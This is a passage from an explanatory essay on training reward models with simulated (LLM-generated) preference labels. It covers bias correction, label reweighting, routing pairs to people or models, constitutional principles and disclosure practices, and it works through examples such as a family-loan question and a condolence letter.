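where B is the simulator's bias, S is the part of the human labels' variance that the simulator can't explain, and n is the number of human labels. For the loan question, with a bias of 0.28 and 200 human labels, a is 0.99, so the simulator has almost no say. For a rare kind of question with five human labels, a is 0.65. The estimate then averages 80 percent for A, with a typical error of 17 points, compared with 20 for the five labels alone.

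That is an improvement by the usual measure, but the method now tends to understate minorities. On average it reports a minority of 20 percent where the real one is 30, and the gap is largest for the rarest questions. A developer who cares about the average over many questions may well accept this, but one who wants to know how people divide on each question should not. The largest preference experiment in *ABC-Align* also used UltraFeedback, whose published labels came from a language model, so it probably shows how well the method recovers a reference labeler's choices more than how well it recovers people's.

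### Weighting labels by their usefulness

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* describes a method that keeps all the labels and learns how much each should count. The method starts with a small trusted set of preferences and trains a reward model on the large mixed dataset. For each training label, it calculates how the model's loss on the trusted set would change if that label counted slightly more or less. It then adjusts the labels' weights and trains again.

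The synthetic labels in the mix came from Gemini 3 Flash, which judged the same 155,577 pairs that visitors to Arena had judged. Its labels matched the visitors' choices 68 percent of the time and differed on about 49,600 pairs. Because only one visitor judged each pair, we can't tell how many of those visitors misclicked and how many held a different view. A labeler that always gave the majority's answer to questions like the loan question would match visitors' choices about as often.

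The researchers trained reward models on 45,000 human labels, on 110,000 synthetic ones, and on both. When every label counted equally, the model trained only on human labels performed best. With learned weights, the mixture beat the human labels alone. The method can also help when trusted data is scarce. For a fixed number of trusted pairs, the researchers got the best results by using 250 to learn the weights and the rest for training.

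The trusted sets held expert questions and problems in mathematics, science and coding. Many of these have a right answer, and qualified people or automatic checks supplied the science and coding labels. The weights are fitted to the trusted set, so on the loan question they would favor the seventy if a majority vote produced that set. They would favor the thirty if the trusted set were drawn from them, but weights can only amplify labels that exist. Only 200 of the simulator's 10,000 labels favor B, so each would have to count 21 times to bring B up to 30 percent, and some of those 200 may be mistakes.

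### Sending each pair to people or to a model

The developer can also decide who labels each pair. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues (2024) learn a rule that routes each pair to either people or a language model. This approach is promising for minority preferences because the pairs that divide people could get human labels and the rest could get cheaper model labels.

If people split 70 to 30 on 200 of 1,000 pairs and nearly all agree on the rest, a perfect router would send only those 200 to human raters. It would collect about 60 dissenting labels, as many as those pairs would yield if people labeled all 1,000, with a fifth as many human labels. The reward model's training data would also have the dissenting labels on the pairs where people disagree, which a single corrected average can't provide.

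The 200 contested pairs are hard to identify beforehand. Sending people the pairs the model is least certain about fails on the loan question, where the simulator is 98 percent sure. If it is equally sure about easy pairs, the router picks more or less at random. People then see about 40 contested pairs and give 12 dissenting labels, and the model contributes perhaps three more. Better signals exist, but the best detector of contested pairs described earlier ranked them correctly only 65 percent of the time.

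Statistical methods for choosing which pairs to label have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues explain that under the Bradley-Terry model, the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that one answer wins, so a comparison carries little information when p is close to 0 or 1. For the loan question, the true value of p(1 − p) is 0.21, but a reward model trained on simulated labels would put it at 0.02, and the method would choose other pairs. Some of these methods also favor raters whose choices follow the common reward most closely, so they would tend to stop selecting the thirty.

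A developer can guard against this by collecting human labels on a random sample of the pairs that went to the model. In the example of the router that picks at random, 800 pairs go to the model and 160 of them are contested. Human labels on 100 of the 800 would include about eight dissents, while the simulator's labels would lead the developer to expect two. This audit would cost $130 at Banerjee and colleagues' prices.

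## Which preference questions can be left to simulated feedback

A developer who can afford to audit only some kinds of question needs good reasons for leaving the rest to a model. A model can defensibly replace raters when their opinions wouldn't have changed the label, or when their opinions shouldn't decide it. That requires at least one of three conditions:

1. Someone can check which answer is better without asking about anybody's taste.
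2. In every group the answer affects, people largely agree, and the model agrees with them.
3. A published rule settles the label, whatever a particular rater prefers.

The loan question meets none of the three conditions. No test shows whether a brother should sign a paper, thirty of the hundred raters prefer the gift, and no published rule covers the matter.

### Answers that can be checked

Simulated annotators agree with people more on matters of fact than on matters of taste. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Skywork AI assembled 40 million preference pairs, with people labeling a much smaller "gold" set. The researchers relabeled the gold pairs in four ways and counted how often each one matched the original label.

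| Who relabeled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models plus human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labeled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

The models matched the gold labels less often than unaided people did, by 6 points on objective pairs and 13 on subjective ones. But the gold labels are not a neutral reference, because they came from fewer than 20 annotators, some of whom also wrote the paper. The annotators used search engines and language models, followed editable guidelines that a model had drafted for each pair, and discarded pairs they couldn't decide. The gold labels are therefore careful, assisted answers on objective pairs, where unaided people missed them about a fifth of the time, but on subjective pairs they reflect the judgment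 of one small team.

If a model is right on 75 percent of objective pairs, its labels still need checking. Skywork's annotators had to look up factual claims and have code executed. Liu, Zeng and colleagues think language models handle mathematics and code more reliably than non-expert annotators. They may well be right, but a checked answer is safer than an unchecked one from either source.

LLM judges can also miss errors that a simple check would catch. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, compared how researchers and four open-weight LLM judges weighed citations in answers to scientific questions. In a set of 169 pairs, each standard-deviation increase in mismatches between an answer's citations and its reference list lowered its chance of winning with the researchers by 10.1 percentage points. The judges showed no such strong penalty, although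 their prompt told them to consider the appropriate use of citations. Unlike the researchers, the judges couldn't open the cited sources, but a short script can find mismatches by comparing the citation numbers in the text with the reference list. When Hou and colleagues corrupted the reference lists, the judges did react to wrong years and scrambled titles, but an answer lost only 2 to 4 points when its links were swapped to point to the wrong papers. The condition should therefore require the developer to run the check.

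Sorting the questions also introduces errors. At Skywork, language models tagged each pair as objective or subjective, and people who reviewed 500 items accepted 87.4 percent of the tags, which suggests that about one in eight was wrong. If a question of taste were tagged as objective, the model would answer it and no one would notice. The review results don't show how many of the errors were of this kind.

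### Agreement in every affected group

To meet the second condition, a developer has to show both that the model matches each group and that the group's members rarely dissent. If 59 randomly chosen members of a group all pick answer A, the developer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the group prefer B, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. At the $1.30 a label estimated earlier, that costs about $77 for one pair and one group, or $767 for ten groups. But if 3 percent of a group prefer B, 59 raters will be unanimous only about 17 percent of the time, so a developer would need a larger sample and a test that allows some dissent.

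Spreading the 59 labels over 59 similar pairs requires one label per pair, but it puts an upper limit on the average dissent across those pairs, not on the dissent for any one pair.

Whether a 5 percent minority matters also depends on whether the same people are in it each time. An assistant trained on the majority's labels disappoints each person occasionally if different people dissent on each question, but it consistently serves the same people badly if they dissent every time. To distinguish these cases, researchers need records that link each label to a rater, because the group-wise tests described earlier work only if the consistent dissenters share a recorded trait.

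The 84 percent on Skywork's subjective pairs doesn't satisfy this condition. The models had seen how one team judged similar pairs, so the figure measures how well they learned that team's preferences. Liu, Zeng and colleagues concede that their protocol "may not fully capture minority preferences". They say they avoided conflicting labels because reward models trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to pick up irrelevant cues such as text format, though they describe these early experiments as under-studied. Writing down what each preference depends on seemed to help.

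### Stated principles in place of votes

Defenders of AI feedback can reject the comparison with raters. Constitutional AI applies stated principles and was never meant to poll a population, so on this view a label that departs from a 70-to-30 split among raters is no more a mistake than a court ruling that departs from an opinion poll. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that a written constitution lets developers and the public understand and debate a model's values, which they can't do with "opaque choices by crowdworkers". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly defends the Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave, by pointing to its "explicit, legible rules" and the process for changing them.

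This argument is strong, and it explains why a 30 percent minority shouldn't always get 30 percent of the labels. People can read a rule and object to it, which they can't do for every verdict in a large preference dataset. But the argument holds only where the principle decides the label. Anthropic's principle about the wise and friendly person doesn't decide the loan question. Such a person could give either answer, so the label would come from the model's idea of that person.

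### Who writes the principles

Anthropic's researchers chose the original principles themselves, but in a later experiment the public drafted them. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 U.S. adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and geography but not by race. The participants wrote 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. Moderators removed duplicates and unusable statements, leaving 275.

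To choose among these, the researchers let an algorithm sort voters into opinion groups by their votes, and it found two. They scored each statement by group-aware consensus:

GAC(s) = P(agree with s in group 1) × P(agree with s in group 2)

Multiplying the groups' agreement rates keeps a large group from outvoting a small one. If everyone in one group agrees with a statement and no one in the other does, the score is 0, whatever the sizes of the groups. To keep the two constitutions comparable, the researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution. This produced a cutoff of 0.723, which a statement passes if about 85 percent of each group agrees with it. The researchers say there was no "true" threshold to aim for.

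Suppose the hundred raters voted on the statement "The AI should advise a written agreement for loans within a family", and seventy agreed. If the thirty dissenters were spread evenly over both groups, the score would be 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. No matter how the raters were divided into two groups, the score couldn't exceed 0.70, so the statement would fail. A statement in favor of the gift would fail too. The procedure protects the thirty from a rule they reject, but the constitution would have no rule on family loans. The feedback model would still have to label the pair, using some general principle that everyone could accept.

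Huang and colleagues mention the alternative of keeping every statement and varying how often training draws it. Since Constitutional AI draws one principle at random for each comparison, a developer could keep both loan statements and draw one 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. If the feedback model followed whichever statement it was given, its labels would reproduce the raters' split. Nobody seems to have tried this on questions that divide raters.

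The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions than the one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and did about as well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, the public model tended to reframe them positively instead of refusing. These results don't show that it followed the public's wishes, because the researchers had no direct measure of how closely it kept to its principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* also points out that the chosen principles govern the model even for users who disagreed with them.

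### Who interprets vague ones

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests a way to test whether a rule settles a case. Several "reasonable interpreters" each decide whether a given action complies with the rule. An interpreter counts as reasonable if its reading relies on the text, has legal or practical support and doesn't contradict itself. The entropy of their verdicts measures how ambiguous the rule is for that case. With ten interpreters, the entropy is 0 bits if they all agree, about 0.47 bits if they split nine to one, and 1 bit if they split evenly.

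Low entropy is good evidence that a published rule determines the label, provided that some of the interpreters are people. Ten language models might agree because they share a leaning, as the judge panels described earlier did.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of a set of value-laden prompts, and a reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. But OpenAI calls the Spec "inherently underspecified" and warns that the results depend on which model does the ranking. The ranking model had also learned from human preference data, so its reading of a vague rule may reflect the tastes of earlier raters. Applying a vague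 rule doesn't remove raters' tastes, and it makes it harder to tell whose tastes they were.

More specific principles leave less room for this. *C3AI* (2025) cites research in which a few general principles made assistants relatively harmless, while specific ones gave better control over finer details of behavior. It also notes that no one had yet studied how closely a model trained on a constitution follows each principle.

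Members of the public can write specific principles too. In *CoVal*, an OpenAI study by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), participants wrote and rated criteria for individual prompts. The full dataset covers 986 prompts and keeps criteria that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is that it should include relevant Islamic context.

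A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues say that it "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives". Even in the full version, a criterion's weight grows with the number of people who rated it. When a participant wrote in a criterion, only that participant rated it, so it counts half as much as a criterion with the same average rating from sixteen people.

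In a follow-up study with new answers, scores from these criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75 percent of comparisons, but an individual's choice on only slightly more than 60 percent. Publicly written criteria can therefore represent a crowd's overall judgment fairly well but predict its members' individual choices poorly.

### Overruling a minority openly

Developers reply that some preferences should lose. A user who wants instructions for making a poison may feel strongly about it and be able to explain why, but the possible victims don't take part in the comparison. The same applies to some majority preferences. OpenAI set aside some of the changes its participants favored "based on principle or feasibility", partly because people who judge one answer at a time don't weigh risks such as mass political manipulation.

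The reply is right about cases like these, which shouldn't be settled by counting votes, human or simulated. It justifies a rule that sets out what the assistant will refuse and why, but not a simulated label that records the refusal as the answer people prefer. If 30 of 100 raters wanted the dangerous answer, the dataset can keep those 30 votes while a separate rule overrides them in training. Critics can then see how many people the rule overrides and argue about whether it is too broad.

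The reply also doesn't apply to the loan question, since a gift without paperwork endangers nobody. It doesn't apply to most disputes over length, tone or custom either.

### Four hard cases

Tests can show whether code works. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts a list of dates, and two models each write one. The developer should first run both programs on the same tests, preferably tests that neither model wrote. If only one program passes, that result is the label. If both pass, the developer should record a tie on correctness. Any remaining differences are matters of taste, such as whether a beginner wants a comment on every line, and a judge that breaks the tie adds a preference that the tests don't support.

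In one borderline refusal case, a user says he has lost the key to his own filing cabinet and asks how to pick the lock. One answer explains how, and the other declines. The developer should first measure how consistently people and models apply the published rule to this request. If nearly all of them read it the same way, a simulated label is defensible. If they disagree, the developer should record a tie and ask whoever maintains the rule to clarify it. An LLM judge would probably favor the answer that explains, since LLM judges have leaned toward compliance on pairs that divided people.

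A clear rule may require a model to refuse without settling how it should refuse, and human raters are needed to judge that. In one *CoVal* example, a user wants to adopt a child from Guatemala with forged papers. Two versions of GPT-5 refused, but only one clearly explained the penalties and recommended local legal experts, as the participants' criteria required.

Suppose a bride asks whether she may request money instead of presents, which is normal in some families and rude in others. The developer should first measure how people divide within and between communities, for example with ten raters from each of five communities. If opinion divides by custom, the right advice depends on this bride's guests, whom she can describe, so the label should favor an answer that asks about them over one that assumes a custom. A simulated annotator may well get this wrong, because judges have given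 low scores to answers that ask for clarification. Once she has described her family, raters who know its customs can judge the advice.

Suppose a user asks for a condolence letter, and one draft is short and plain while the other is warm and mentions prayer. No test or rule applies, and the user may not be able to say in advance which tone is right. The developer should first have several people judge the pair twice, some days apart. If most preferences are slight and change on the second round, the pair should be labeled a tie. If the preferences are stable but the raters disagree, the developer should recruit more raters and keep every vote for a distributional reward model. Some of those raters should be people who have received condolence letters, because the letter affects the bereaved reader as much as the writer.

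There is little direct evidence about condolence letters, but *CoVal* has a related example. A parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay, and one of the four core criteria is to encourage the parent to express unconditional love. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that some people may find this inappropriate as a norm, and suggest removing the criterion to see whether the ranking of models changes. A simulated annotator's preference for the warmer letter would involve an unstated assumption of the same kind. A deployed assistant can avoid the problem by offering both drafts and letting the user choose.

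### What to disclose

Anyone who trains on simulated labels needs to know how they were made. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, propose 45 questions on five cards for people who use language models as judges in data labeling, training or evaluation. They object that users often rely on earlier studies to validate a judge and don't test it again on a new task. The table applies some of their questions to a preference dataset.

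| Question on the cards | A useful answer for a dataset of simulated labels |
|---|---|
| How does the task affect different populations? | The judge's agreement with raters in each group, and which groups had no raters |
| Whose values do the criteria embed? | Who wrote the principles, who voted on them and which statements the developer dropped |
| What is the judge's function? | Whether it supplied labels, rewards or evaluations, and whether one model did several of these |
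| Which model and which prompt? | The exact version, date of access, settings and full text of the prompt |
| How is the final score computed? | Whether 0.98 means one model's certainty or the share of people who agree |
| Are non-aggregated results available? | Each rater's and each judge's separate votes |
| What are the limitations? | The kinds of question that no person audited |

Chehbouni and colleagues also ask whether the concept should be evaluated at all, which is a fair question to ask before scoring condolence letters.

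None of the 45 questions asks developers to mark, record by record, whether a label came from a person or a model. A mixed dataset needs that mark, because without it nobody can later reweight the simulated labels or use the human ones to correct them. Developers should also publish the pairs they couldn't decide. Skywork's annotators discarded theirs, but the next developer could have used a list of them, sorted by type of request, to decide where to recruit raters.
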